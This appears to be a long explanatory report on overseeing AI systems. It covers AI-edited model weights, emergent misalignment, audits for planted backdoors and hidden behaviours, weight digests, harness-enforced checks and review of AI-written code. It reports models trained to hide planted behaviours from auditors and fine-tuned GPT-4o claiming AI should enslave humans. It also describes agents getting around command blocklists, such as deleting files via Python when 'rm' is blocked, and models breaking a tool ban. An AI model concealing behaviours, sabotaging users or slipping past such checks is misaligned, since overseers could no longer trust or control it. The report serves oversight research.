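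Skianis and Likas measured side effects of this kind. They asked four frontier models to edit the weights of Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has 494 million, so that it would perform one of six small tasks, such as giving antonyms or translating English words into French. Over 16 runs, updates by Google's Gemini 4 Argon lowered accuracy on the other five tasks by an average of 13 points. Two of those updates changed only 4,478 weights. The edits by two Claude models left the general language measures unchanged, so edits don't always cause damage.

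The worst cases came from a variant in which Gemini received the test inputs without the answers. Its updates for two arithmetic tasks scored 100% on unseen numbers, but they also raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, to 34 in one case and 752,686 in the other. A reviewer who tested only arithmetic would have approved the second model, even though it could do almost nothing except add.

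### Emergent misalignment

Ordinary fine-tuning can have stranger side effects. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming examples in which the assistant wrote code with security holes without telling the user. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, including claims that AI should enslave humans, while the original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers.

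Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment, meaning that narrow training produces broad bad behaviour. In one of their controls, the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a security class, and the broad effect did not appear, even though the assistant's code was still insecure. The model trained without that explanation seems to have learned something about the kind of assistant that would sabotage a user, as well as about code.

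Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, studied why the damage from narrow fine-tuning is so uneven from one question to the next. They tried different learning schedules for one narrow fine-tune, looking for a version that learned the task equally well and behaved better elsewhere, but found no strong example. However, the models' internal activations on the test questions before the fine-tune helped predict how bad each answer would be afterwards.

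They also found that fine-tuning shifted the activations for training prompts and for unrelated test prompts in similar directions. This looks like a large version of the two-dimensional example, in which one correction affects every input that overlaps with k. The similarity is only a correlation, so it doesn't prove that the shared shift causes the bad answers. Still, it suggests why reviewing the training data, which in Betley's case never mentioned ruling the world, isn't enough.

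### Weights edited by another model

Until recently, people who edited weights directly needed a theory of what the weights did. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, published in November 2026, Rikiya Takehi and colleagues at MIT gave that work to GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model. Astra received the weights of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open-weight model, in a Python session. It could run Qwen on 50 batches of practice problems but could not compute gradients.

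When the small model reasons before answering, it often repeats phrases such as "Wait, let me reconsider" until it reaches its output limit. Astra traced the loops to one direction in the model's internal activations and changed 131,072 weights in two layers, about 0.016% of the total. The score on MATH-500 rose from 7.9% to 48.1%, and the share of answers that reached the limit fell from 93% to 33%.

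Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, repeated the experiment with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and wrote the grading rules in advance. The unedited model scored 6.7%. After edits based on 10, 25 and 50 batches of practice, it scored 51.4%, 55.2% and 58.1%. Claude's edits worked differently from Astra's. They scaled down a layer just before the output, which lowers the scores of all tokens in proportion. They also made "Wait" less likely and made the marker that ends the model's reasoning more likely.

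Scaling the scores down has the same effect as raising the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice of the next token is. In the earlier example of two tokens with scores of 2 and 1, multiplying both scores by 0.6 moves the probabilities from 73% and 27% to about 65% and 35%. Kundu therefore tested the scaling alone, which raised the MATH-500 score to between 20.9% and 22.1% and accounted for 28% to 35% of the gain. On IFEval, a test of instruction following, it accounted for nearly all of the gain. A deployer could have gotten this share of the gains by raising the temperature in the harness, without changing the weights.

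Kundu also let Claude edit Gemma 3 270M, a small Google model that rarely loops. Its score went from 9.2% to 8.3%, a change within the margin of error. Takehi and colleagues had found no real improvement on that model either. Both results suggest that the edits to Qwen reduced its looping and added little or no mathematical ability. In Kundu's test, every MATH-500 answer that the unedited Qwen model finished was correct.

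Syed made a comparison that Takehi's study lacked. Switching off the reasoning mode, again without editing anything, gave a score of 41.0%. Ordinary training of only 1,398 weights, chosen by the size of their gradients, gave scores of 41.0% and 44.8% in two samples with a limit of 4,096 tokens. The unedited model with reasoning switched on scored 15.4% under that limit. Training 1,398 randomly chosen weights gave only 16.3%, but training 139,750 weights worked even when they were chosen at random. Training took less than ten minutes on one graphics processor.

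Astra's edit did have an advantage when answers could be long. In Syed's tests with a limit of 32,768 tokens, it scored 52.1%, against 45.7% for his edit of 1,398 weights. Adding a half-strength version of his larger edit to Astra's raised the score to 62.2%. Astra's contribution is real, but much smaller than the jump from 7.9% to 48.1% suggests.

The method is also unreliable. In *Exploring Weight-Space Programming*, Hu, Tang and colleagues (2026) ran 16 searches with Astra as the editor. Three of the searches used the same mathematical task and the same model, and their edits gained 29.45, 5.00 and 27.30 points. In six of the 16 searches, Astra kept the original weights because it could not confirm that its candidates helped. This was sometimes justified. One candidate for a larger Qwen model gained almost 30 points on the practice problems but lost 0.35 points on the held-out test.

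*Self-WSP* (2026) removes the separate editor. A small model proposes edits to its own weights, and the software keeps an edit only if the new version solves enough additional questions. Each accepted edit also changes the model that proposes the next one. A log would show which edits passed the test, but they could all be accepted without anyone understanding them.

### Prompting, training and steering on the same task

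Skianis and Likas compared prompts and weight changes directly. Their small model had to perform each of the six tasks after seeing 16 examples, either in the prompt or through a change to its weights. They also tested a simple form of steering. Steering adds a fixed vector to a model's activations while it runs, to push its output in some direction. Here they wrote the vector into the weights, which has the same effect.

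| Method | Antonyms | English to French | Doubling a number | Mean of all runs, six tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| 16 examples in the prompt | 93.6% | 86.8% | 80.6% | 89.3% |
| Fine-tuning of all weights | 90.5% | 79.3% | 99.8% | 86.5% |
| LoRA | 90.0% | 75.2% | 99.1% | 87.9% |
| Direct edit by Claude Fable 5.1 | 84.2% | 82.2% | 99.5% | 88.5% |
| Fixed steering vector | 85.5% | 48.4% | 0.3% | 56.2% |

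Apart from steering, the methods that used examples were about equally accurate. Steering was nearly as good on antonyms but useless on arithmetic, perhaps because the same push cannot produce a different calculation for every number. The figures for the direct edits include only runs that finished. If unfinished runs are counted as they stood, Claude Opus 5.5's score drops from 90.4% to 80.5%, below the score for ordinary training.

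The methods differed much more when Skianis and Likas changed the format of the question. With a question-and-answer wording, the prompt with examples still scored 89%, but the rank-one trained update fell to 48% and Fable's direct edit fell to 13%. The editing models had mostly changed the weights by adding small detectors that respond to the original format, so the edits did little when the format changed. When Skianis and Likas told an editing model about four wordings in advance, average accuracy across them rose from 32% to 78%, but accuracy on the original wording fell from 93% to 84%.

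A behaviour in the weights can therefore depend on text in the deployer's harness. A programmer who tidies a template by replacing "Input:" with "Question:" could switch off a behaviour that had been edited into the model, and neither the weight file nor its history would show a change. The experiment used a very small model and tasks with one-word answers, so the size of the effect may be quite different for a large model with a rule such as "never offer discounts".

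The editors also drew on prior knowledge of the tasks, typing word pairs into their code beyond the documented examples. These additional pairs covered between 0% and 98% of the hidden test inputs. When Skianis and Likas allowed Fable only the 16 supplied pairs, it scored 79.5% on one dataset, compared with 85.5% to 87.5% for the training methods. To find out where an edited model got its answers, an auditor would need the editor's whole session as well as the examples the editor received.

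### Why a difference between weights is not an explanation

Anyone with both versions of a model can subtract one from the other and list every weight that changed. The list is exact and complete, but it usually doesn't answer the questions an overseer has. The edits to the looping Qwen model illustrate this well, because several editors repaired the same fault:

| Edit | Place in the model | Weights changed | MATH-500 before and after |
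|---|---|---|---|
| Takehi and colleagues, Astra | Layers 15 and 19 | 131,072 | 7.9% to 48.1% |
| Kundu, Claude, 10 batches | Output side, including layers 20 to 23 | 18.5 million | 6.7% to 51.4% |
| Kundu, Claude, 50 batches | Output side | 6,144 | 6.7% to 58.1% |
| Hu and colleagues, first search | One column in layer 23 | 1,023 | 8.35% to 37.80% |
| Hu and colleagues, second search | The same matrix in layer 23 | 1,037,572 | Gain of 5.00 points |

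The number of changed weights doesn't predict the effect. Hu and colleagues found that one edit achieved about a sixth of the gain of another in the same matrix, despite being a thousand times larger. Location is little better as a predictor, since edits in quite different parts of the model stopped the same loops.

Some differences between two sets of weights have no effect on the model's output. Reordering the units in a hidden layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, can move almost every number in the file without changing the function the model computes. A reviewer who only subtracted one set of weights from the other might think that somebody had replaced the whole model. Similarly, in a rank-16 LoRA, the 16 rows of A and the matching columns of B can be reordered together in about 21 trillion ways without changing the product BA.

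The parts of a change also may not have separate effects. Syed split his edit of 1,398 weights into two pieces. Each piece alone let the model finish its reasoning on about 65 of 500 problems, while both together let it finish about 342, so there is no good way to say which of the weights fixed the problem.

Short descriptions can also leave out important details. Kundu wrote in a summary that Astra "subtracted" the loop direction from the weights. Syed checked the published file and found that the edit subtracts six times the component along that direction. A component of 1 becomes 1 − 6 = −5, so the edit reverses the signal and makes it five times as strong. "Subtracted" is correct, but most readers would take it to mean that the edit removed the signal.

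An explanation of what a change to the weights does has to be testable. Syed's training, for example, concentrated on a few internal channels whose values are almost constant, and he suspected that changing them amounted to adding a fixed vector at every step. To test this, he added three fixed vectors to the unedited model while it ran. With them, the model scored 45.8% on 96 problems, compared with 42.7% for a model with an edit confined to those channels and 11.5% for the original. The result supports his account of those channels, but he did not test whether the rest of his larger edits work the same way.

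Another approach is to require an explanation before accepting an edit. *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models* (2026) forbids training and requires every edit to be interpretable. This rule is attractive for oversight, but it covers only what the editor writes. Someone who edits a conventionally trained model still has to account for all the existing weights.

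### Can AI systems read weights for us?

People can't read billions of numbers, but perhaps another model can. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) tested this at the Alan Turing Institute in London, in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*. They gave two models a network that Astra had written to play the video game Breakout, and asked for an equivalent Python program. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. But Astra had built this network from a simple plan, using only 815 non-zero weights out of 20,486, and trained networks are far less tidy. Given three trained networks for newly invented games, Astra worked out the board layout but mostly missed how the game worked.

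More worryingly, Kundu found that Claude tended to give the answer one would expect, even when the weights suggested a different one. He removed the input and output layers from three small language models, one trained on Python code, one on romanised Japanese and one on English, and asked Claude what each had learned from. Claude answered "English" in all 15 runs. Its analysis of the Python model had revealed an unusually large set of characters, which suited source code better than English prose, but Claude explained this away. In another experiment, Claude had to identify the control task a network had been trained for. In 47 of 56 runs, it named a well-known benchmark whose inputs and outputs had the same shape as the network's.

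Kundu's controls show that Claude did get some information from the weights. It recognised all ten untrained networks as untrained. In all 15 runs on the language models, it also found the component that copies earlier text, which Kundu had located separately by running the models. Claude was worse at inferring where structure came from than at finding it, but an auditor will often want to know the origin, for example whether a provider trained a model on confidential medical records.

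### Finding planted behaviours

Researchers test auditing methods by training a bad behaviour into a model and asking auditors to find it. Goworek and colleagues gave Astra the weights of small language models as plain text and didn't let it run any code. It picked out a model poisoned during its original training in 10 of 10 runs, one poisoned by later training in 7 of 10, and a malicious adapter in 23 of 32 cases. However, it never found the trigger that activates the bad behaviour or described the behaviour itself. Such a result might justify closer investigation, but a deployer wouldn't know from it what to guard against.

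In Kundu's study, Claude had to identify which of two fine-tuned models always repeated the user's suggestion. It was right in all 6 runs using only the weights, while Astra had failed in all 4 attempts in the original study. But the 6 runs covered only three pairs of models, and Claude gave the same reasons both times for each pair. Counted by pair, Claude was right three times out of three, which guessing would achieve one time in eight. Kundu had also supplied the vocabulary, which may have made the task easier.

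Auditors who can run the models and read the training data have more to work with. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) gave an AI agent various tools and asked it to separate malicious fine-tunes from harmless ones. The detection rates below apply when the agent wrongly accuses 1% of the harmless fine-tunes:

| Tools available to the agent | Malicious fine-tunes detected |
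|---|---|
| Asking the models questions | 1.4% |
| Running benchmarks | 19.4% |
| Viewing the training data | 23.1% |
| All three | 35.6% |
| Full set, including Python | 56.2% |

More tools did not always help. Adding a tool that summarises the training data cut one combination's detection rate from 47.7% to 4.2%. Even a 1% false-alarm rate produces many false alarms when malicious fine-tunes are rare. If one fine-tune in a thousand were malicious, the best agent would catch about 56 of the 100 malicious ones in a batch of 100,000 and wrongly flag about 1,000 harmless ones. A provider could therefore use the agent to choose which jobs a person should examine, but not to block customers automatically.

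The poor result for questioning the models is unsurprising, since a developer can train a model not to disclose its behaviours. *AuditBench* (2026) planted behaviours in versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, and then trained those versions not to disclose them. After this training, they disclosed the behaviours far less often but still showed them. Models that had learned a behaviour from written descriptions disclosed it more readily than models that had learned it only from demonstrations.

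Auditors who also have the original model can compare how the two versions behave instead of subtracting their weights. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares the scores that a fine-tuned model and its base give to possible next tokens, to infer the goal of the fine-tuning. A person can read the tokens that the fine-tuned model scores much higher than the base does as clues to that goal. But *Diff Mining* cites an argument that narrowly fine-tuned models are unrealistically easy to detect. A real update may contain thousands of intended changes that hide the one an auditor is looking for.

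Harder exercises support this concern. *Diff Mining* describes competitions in which teams had to find 52 hidden biases in a reward model, the model that scores answers during reinforcement learning. Some teams failed even after tens of hours. The paper also mentions an auditing team that classified only one of five models correctly.

A different method uses further training to test for hidden behaviours. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) measures how fast a model learns a suspected behaviour, assuming that a model which already has it will learn it quickly. The share of weights that the auditor allows to change is critical to the test. The auditor also has to suspect the right behaviour first, and needs permission to train the model, which outsiders rarely get.

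### What digests and signatures prove

Checking whether a model's weights have changed is much easier than finding out what the change does. A digest is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and with a standard method such as SHA-256, changing even one weight produces a different digest. The provider links its identity to the file by signing the digest with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of that secret key signed exactly this file.

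A digest of the weights file is useful for oversight because it links an evaluation to a particular version of the model. If an auditor publishes the digest of the file she tested, a hospital that downloads the model can check that it has the same file. If someone later maliciously changes 1,023 of the weights, the digests will no longer match.

But a signature doesn't show how a model behaves. A provider can sign a model that contains a planted trigger, and will do so in good faith if it doesn't know the trigger is there. A mismatched digest doesn't show how much has changed, because reordering the hidden units produces a new digest even though the behaviour stays the same, and so does an edit that ruins the model. Kundu also compared the files part by part and confirmed that everything outside Claude's edits was identical to the original. This shows where to look, but someone still has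 to test what the edited parts do.

Digests are also of little use for checking a hosted model. The customer never receives the file and has to trust the provider about which one the server loaded, unless the provider offers some technical proof. Even the right file can behave differently depending on how it is run. Syed's three vectors and Kundu's temperature settings both changed a model's answers without changing its weights. A hospital that wants the model its auditor tested therefore needs to check the settings and the code that runs the model, as well as the digest of the weights.

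## What can code around a model enforce that a prompt cannot?

The instruction "do not delete files" in a system prompt makes the model less likely to write a deletion command, but if the model writes one anyway, the instruction cannot stop it from running.

Code in the harness acts after the model outputs a tool call and before the harness runs the command. A programmer can add a check there that refuses any command to delete files and sends the model an error message. The model may then try something else, but the files have not been deleted. The check works the same way whatever the weights are and whatever instructions the model has read on a web page. In tests by McCauley and colleagues, models often broke a ban on all tools, whereas a harness that offers no tools enforces the same ban every time.

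Some software developers now want code to enforce human oversight. *What Should I Do?* (Choudhuri, Moussaoui and colleagues, 2026) turned the answers of 860 Microsoft developers into 35 guidelines for using AI at work. In August and September 2026, the researchers asked another 258 developers at Microsoft, GitHub and Pfizer to rate the guidelines. Of those who answered yes or no, 94% wanted to adopt a guideline that AI should hold consequential changes for human sign-off, and 86% wanted to prohibit AI from changing live systems or security settings on its own. One respondent wanted "intentional human gates, enforced by actual governance tools (hooks, vs prompts)". A hook is a script that the harness runs automatically at a fixed point, such as before each command.

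The survey didn't ask everyone to choose between hooks and prompts, so it isn't clear how many developers share this view. Choudhuri and colleagues suggest turning the guidelines into "skills", instruction files that an agent loads when a task calls for them. But an instruction in a skill to stop before a consequential change is still a prompt, so it has the weakness the respondent wanted to avoid.

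### Where the checks fail

A permission gate compares a proposed action with a list of allowed or forbidden ones, so it stops only what its author thought of. Suppose it blocks "rm", the usual Linux command for deleting files. An agent trying to free up disk space could still write a short Python program that deletes the folder, or overwrite every file with an empty one. Restricting the effect of a command is safer than restricting its wording. If the agent's account can only read the folder, the operating system blocks every method of deletion. This doesn't help when the task requires write access, because an agent that can edit a file can also empty it.

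A validator checks the content of a proposal. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) describes one for industrial plants. When a pump fails, a language model proposes a way to recover, and the validator, a separate program, accepts or rejects it. If the proposal is rejected, the reason is added to the prompt and the model tries again. After a fixed number of failed attempts, a conventional safety system takes over.

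The fastest validator checks a proposal against a description of the plant, for example whether the named valve exists. It doesn't check the physics, so it can accept a temperature target that is within the permitted range but unreachable because the cooling valve is already fully open. A simulation of the plant catches this error but takes longer, and it can be wrong where it differs from the plant. Vyas and colleagues explain how to build such a system in their tutorial, but they report no performance figures, so readers can't tell how often it works.

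Typed outputs make the model fill in a form with fixed fields. *Compiled AI* (Trooskens, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an insurer deciding whether to pay for a GLP-1 drug, a medicine for diabetes and obesity. A model reads the patient's notes and fills in four fields: whether the patient has type 2 diabetes, an A1C value (a measure of blood sugar), the body mass index (BMI), and whether earlier treatments have failed. Ordinary code then approves everyone with diabetes, and everyone with a BMI of at least 30 whose earlier treatments have failed.

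If the form requires true or false, it can exclude an answer such as "probably". But if the model reads that a patient's mother has diabetes and mistakenly enters "true" for the patient, the form accepts the entry and the code approves the drug. Trooskens and colleagues acknowledge that such checks catch structural errors but not false content.

The example also shows that a check can cover the wrong value. The specification requires the BMI to be between 10 and 100, but the program instead sends implausible A1C values to a human reviewer, although A1C plays no part in the decision. Unless the separate extraction step checks the BMI, a lost decimal point that turns 28.0 into 280 would help a patient qualify. The program's audit entry contains only the decision and the version of the rules, so an auditor would need another record to find the mistake.

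The harness can also pause until a named person approves an action, but it can't make that person read or understand what they approve. Someone who approves the command "run cleanup.sh" may never see what the script contains, and the agent may be able to edit the script after the approval. There may also be too much for people to review. One developer in the survey wrote that "Humans are not going to be able to keep up", and another has a second model review changes before the team does.

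All of these checks need an exact rule, and many rules aren't exact. It is easy to program "do not delete files" but not "do not delete anything the user might still need". In *Not Self-Decidable* (2026), a person sorted 54 rules of FINRA, which regulates brokers in the United States, into checkable rules that a fixed procedure can settle, rules that require judgement, and an ambiguous group in between. With the ambiguous group excluded, the models were always right when they unanimously called a rule checkable, but they identified only 10% of the checkable rules this way, which is at most five rules. *Executable Governance for AI* (2025), which uses language models to translate policies into executable rules, warns that ambiguous wording can produce incomplete or incorrect rules. An organisation that leaves this translation to a model may strictly enforce a rule that differs from its policy.

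### Raising a threshold from 25% to 30%

Suppose a bank flags a company for review before lending to it if any owner's stake is at least 25%. If the bank raises the threshold to 30%, the only companies that should lose the flag are those whose largest owner holds at least 25% but less than 30%.

| Change | What the record can contain | What needs retesting | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt sentence | Old and new wording, author, date, reason | Many past cases, several times each | Restore the old sentence |
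| Fine-tuning | Training cases, settings, digests of both sets of weights | The threshold, the rest of the screening, unrelated tasks | Load the old weights or remove the adapter |
| Line of code | Old and new number, author, date, reason | Stakes around 25% and 30%, other code that uses the threshold | Restore the old line and install it |

Changing the prompt means replacing "25%" with "30%" in one sentence. As with the office's income limit, the diff doesn't show how the model's decisions change, so the bank has to test this, including on cases unrelated to the threshold.

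In *Confidently Wrong*, Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6 on 68 cases under an invented law on spacecraft certification, in which exceptions have exceptions of their own. The model wrongly rejected seven cases and made no other errors. A prompt that told it to consider each exemption separately cut the wrong rejections to four, but the model then wrongly accepted 20 other cases, and accuracy fell from 90% to 65%. Anyone who retested only the seven original failures would have seen an improvement.

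Restoring the old sentence may not bring back the old behaviour if the provider has changed the model in the meantime.

To fine-tune the model, the bank would relabel past cases whose largest stake is between 25% and 30% from "flag" to "clear" and train the model on them. The number 30 might not appear anywhere in the resulting record. If the training cases include stakes of 28% and 32% but nothing in between, a model that switches at 29% fits them just as well as one that switches at 30%. The bank also has to test the model on unrelated tasks, because even narrow training can have broad side effects. Undoing the change is easy while the bank has the old weights or keeps the change in a separate adapter. With a hosted model, the bank can undo it only if the provider still offers the earlier version.

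Raising the threshold in code means changing "if stake >= 0.25: flag" to "if stake >= 0.30: flag". A reviewer can tell from this line exactly which companies the change affects, and four tests, at 24.9%, 25%, 29.9% and 30%, check both ends of the range. If the bank has stored the stakes, it can run both versions on them and list every company whose result changed. The main risk is that another program, perhaps the one that writes letters to customers, has its own copy of the old number.

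Even in code, changing the number may not be enough, because a legal change often comes with rules about when it applies. Bae (2026), in *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records*, tested programs that decide whether a Korean company counts as a small or medium-sized enterprise. He compared their results with 10,901 yearly records of the status that listed companies had disclosed. Modelling a single transitional provision, which governs how a new rule applies to existing cases, raised agreement from 83–86% to 89–90%. The bank would need to know which threshold applies to a company that applied in December and gets its decision in January. A program that gets this wrong will repeat the mistake for every such company.

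### Should only the harness be allowed to change?

Akhtyamov (2026) argues in *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* that when agents in regulated credit work adapt themselves to a rule change, only the harness should change and the weights should stay fixed. A supervisor expects every change to have a cause, a test, an approver and a way to undo it. An edit to text or code can have all of these, but a new set of weights cannot be broken down into named changes.

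His "harness" includes the instructions in the prompt as well as the software. The argument therefore favours text and code over weights, but gives no reason to prefer code to prompts. It also somewhat overstates how much weights differ from text and code. A bank can record why it trained an adapter, who approved it and which tests it passed, and it can remove the adapter. But it can't supply a readable account of what the training changed, and this is the stronger part of the argument.

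Akhtyamov tested the idea in a simulation with synthetic data and no language model. A fixed rule plays the agent, and the simulation flips 2% of its outcomes at random. A random search through a fixed set of edits proposes the changes. Each run has 23,000 screening alerts. At first, the correct rule is to flag an alert if it is of a relevant type and the owner's stake is at least 25%. Later, the rule changes in one of three ways:

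- The threshold rises to 30%, 40% or 50%.
- Some types of alert no longer count.
- The stake is now the product of all the stakes along a chain of ownership. Someone who owns half of a holding company with a 40% stake in the borrower has an effective stake of 20%.

After any of these changes, the old version flags too many cases. The search looks for a repair, and every proposal has to pass an admission test on half of the past cases, labelled under the new rule. Take a proposal to reduce false alarms. Let n be the number of cases in which a false alarm is possible, b the number of false alarms the proposal removes and c the number it adds. The improvement is

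g = (b − c)/n

and the test requires that

g − 1.96 × √[(b + c)/n² − (b − c)²/n³] > 0

so that chance is an unlikely explanation for the improvement. It also requires that at most 0.5% of the cases that the current version gets right become wrong.

One proposal in the simulation was to stop counting formal designations, one of the alert types, as a reason for a flag. Among 4,561 cases, it removed 287 false alarms and added 4. That net improvement of 6.2% (283/4,561), with a lower bound of 5.5%, easily met the first requirement. But 864 of the 6,696 previously correct cases (12.9%) became wrong because designated owners above the threshold no longer got a flag, so the proposal failed the test.

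Over 90 runs, the test admitted 144 of 7,449 proposals, and none of them increased errors on the half of the past cases that the test never used. Akhtyamov also ran the search with a weaker check, which admitted any change that reduced the errors visible in recent cases. This version admitted 550 changes, of which 309 were harmful. In 49 of the 90 runs, it ended up missing more than 10% of the cases it should have flagged.

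The weaker check failed because of what it could see. Analysts in the simulation review every flagged case but only 5% of the cleared ones, so false alarms are visible and most missed flags are not. The easiest way to reduce visible errors is to flag less. Each cell below gives the rate of false alarms, followed by the rate of missed flags:

| Change of rule | No repair | Weaker check | Admission test |
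|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold rises to 30% | 13.1% / 1.9% | 2.0% / 1.9% | 2.0% / 1.9% |
| Adverse media reports no longer count | 36.9% / 1.8% | 2.0% / 79.7% | 2.0% / 1.8% |
| Effective stake, half of cases with long chains | 27.4% / 1.9% | 2.0% / 32.7% | 2.0% / 1.9% |
| Effective stake, 70% of cases with long chains | 34.5% / 1.8% | 2.1% / 48.0% | 18.1% / 1.8% |

For the bank's change from 25% to 30%, the weaker check did as well as the admission test because raising the threshold was the right repair anyway. When media reports no longer counted, the weaker check produced a screen that looked perfect judged by false alarms alone but missed four out of five cases that mattered.

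After the last change in the table, the system recovered in only 5 of 10 runs, because the correct repair altered so many cases that random noise alone could push the share of new errors above the admission test's limit of 0.5%. With a limit of 1%, the system recovered in all 10 runs.

The absence of harmful changes is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the two halves consist of alternating cases from the same history, labelled by the same rule. A change that passes on one half will almost always pass on the other, as Akhtyamov acknowledges. The comparison with the weaker check is more informative, although the size of the difference depends on his assumption about how many cleared cases analysts review.

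The test also needs labels that reflect the new rule. With outdated labels, it rejected all 8,490 proposals, including 470 that were exactly correct, because the right answer under the new rule counts as wrong under the old one. Somebody therefore has to write the new rule as a program and use it to relabel the past cases. If that program contains a mistake, the search will optimise towards it.

A bank that already has a correct program for the new rule could run it instead of searching for an edit that imitates it. The search is useful only if the agent does something the program can't, such as interpreting documents, and the simulation includes no such task.

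Akhtyamov concedes that the system cannot learn anything that instructions and components cannot express. This doesn't matter for a threshold. In Skianis and Likas's experiments, a small model also did about as well with examples in its prompt as with training. The limitation matters more when the model lacks a skill, such as reading handwritten share registers. The bank would then have to leave that work to people or get a new model approved, which seems reasonable when errors can deny someone a loan. A more serious limitation is that the restriction covers only the bank's own changes. The provider of a hosted model can still change it, and Akhtyamov lists this among the problems his design doesn't solve.

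### A model for each case, or a program written once

Like the office with the income limit, the bank could have a model judge every case or write a decision program once. Several experiments compare the two arrangements.

In *Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?*, Agichtein, Dhole and colleagues (2026) tested two ways of judging whether a document is relevant to a search. In the first, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote three short programs for each search topic, which graded all the documents by looking for features such as words, phrases and dates. The final grade was the average of the three, rounded down. In the second, Claude Sonnet 5.5 graded the documents directly, in batches. They compared both sets of grades with those of trained human assessors on seven collections, using a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce.

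The programs did about as well as Sonnet on four collections of short passages, though the team had used three of them while developing the method. They did worse on the other three collections. When both received 16 human-graded examples per topic, the programs did better than Sonnet on the first four collections but still did worse on two collections of longer documents.

The errors show what each approach is good at. One passage explained "cold bridging", the loss of heat through gaps in a wall's insulation, without using the phrase. Sonnet recognised the passage as relevant, but the programs searched for the phrase and gave the passage the lowest grade. When the search was for what a baby nurse is called, Sonnet accepted a passage saying that the name Fatima means "baby's nurse", which the programs correctly rejected.

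The results from other fields are just as mixed:

| Task | Measure | Model judges each case | Program decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance, web passages (2021) | Agreement with assessors | 0.635 | 0.653 |
| Relevance, COVID-19 research | Agreement with assessors | 0.679 | 0.508 |
| Main fields on invoices | Accuracy | 80.0% | 20.3% |
| Promising company founders | F0.5 score | 25.7% | 25.0% |

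The invoice result comes from Trooskens and colleagues, who used 5,680 scanned invoices in many layouts. A program that relied on fixed text patterns found about one customer name in ten. When the program called a model to read each field and did the rest itself, accuracy rose to 80.0%, the same as for the model alone. On a more structured task, turning 400 requests into calls to the right software function, their system produced a working program in 96% of cases, and tests caught the other 4% before use.

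In the founder study, *From Stochastic Answers to Verifiable Reasoning*, Mahesh, Griffin and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 write rules for predicting which of 4,500 founders would succeed. They say that the rules outperform GPT-4o. A larger share of the founders selected by the rules succeeded (37.5% against 30.0% for GPT-4o), but the rules had a slightly lower F0.5 score, which combines this share with the share of successful founders who were selected and gives the first more weight. The comparison also favours the rules, because the team filtered them using the outcomes of all 4,500 founders, including those on whom they later tested the system, while GPT-4o had no such help.

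Programs are clearly more consistent than models. In the function-calling test, the programs gave the same result every time, while the model did so 95% of the time. *Deterministic Decisions for High-Stakes AI* (2026) rightly treats perfect consistency in deterministic systems as a guarantee of the design rather than a finding.

Consistent answers can still be wrong. Simpson and colleagues reran the seven spacecraft cases that Claude had got wrong, ten times each, and it was wrong all 70 times. They sell a system in which a model writes eligibility rules and a conventional program applies them. The system gave the expected answers in all 225 of their own scenarios, but this is weak evidence of accuracy because those answers came from the same formal rules. On 949 cases from LegalBench, an independent set of legal tasks and so a better test, the system was significantly more accurate than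 each of three leading models. The guarantee still covers only how the program applies the rules. If the model misreads the law when writing them, the program will consistently misapply it.

Researchers have mostly argued that such programs are auditable rather than measuring whether they are. *Metadata-Driven AI* (2026) argues convincingly that the code is itself the explanation. One of the founder rules favours people who attended a top-10 university. Anyone who reads that rule can object to it, whereas people might never discover the same preference in a model. However, Agichtein and colleagues did not measure how well people can check their programs. They also tried four ways of using known errors to correct the programs, and none improved the results on new passages, so people may be able to read a rule without knowing how to improve it.

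Programs cost less than a model when there are many cases. The relevance programs cost between 17 and 49 cents per topic to write and became cheaper than Sonnet after about 200 to 350 documents. A program also can't follow an instruction hidden in a document. But people who can read the program can adapt their documents to it, for example by adding the words it searches for. Agichtein and colleagues mention this risk but did not test it.

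A program is therefore the better choice when the facts are in fixed fields and the rule is exact, as with the bank's threshold. A model is better when the same fact can be worded in many ways, or when nobody can state the rule in advance. Many decisions have parts of both kinds. *Codifying the Judge* (2026) uses programs to evaluate a model's answers and sends the uncertain cases to a language model. *Capital Markets LLM Reliability Score (CM-LRS)* (2026) recommends using a model to interpret requests, code for anything with a single correct answer, and a person for the final decision.

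In the bank's case, a model could extract the owners' stakes from a company's documents, and code could compare them with the 30% threshold. If the model misreads 32% as 23%, the code will apply the rule correctly but clear a company whose owner is above the threshold. The bank can find such errors only if it stores each extracted number with the page it came from and somebody checks a sample against the documents.

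## Can people still check the code that AI writes?

Anyone who knows a little programming can see that the bank changed 0.25 to 0.30 in one line. Coding agents usually produce much longer changes, often spread over several files, and a person still has to decide whether to accept them. Most software teams decide this through pull requests, which are proposed sets of changes to a shared codebase. Colleagues read the diff, comment on it and approve it, and then somebody merges it into the program.

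### What a diff reveals

Someone reading a diff can spot a wrong comparison, a missing check or a confusing name, and can ask the author why the change is necessary. But a diff shows only the changed lines and a few around them. Suppose an agent makes a function return prices in cents instead of euros and updates two files that use it. If a third file also uses the function and still treats the result as euros, customers will pay a hundred times too much, and the diff won't show the line that causes the error.

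Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, collected 1,000 known bugs from 98 open-source projects and 800 from two large codebases at one company, each with the pull request that introduced it. Only 46% of the open-source bugs and 23% of the company's bugs were visible in the diff. To find the others, a reviewer had to look at other files, know the project or run the program. A language model classified the bugs, and its labels agreed reasonably well with human labels in a sample of 40.

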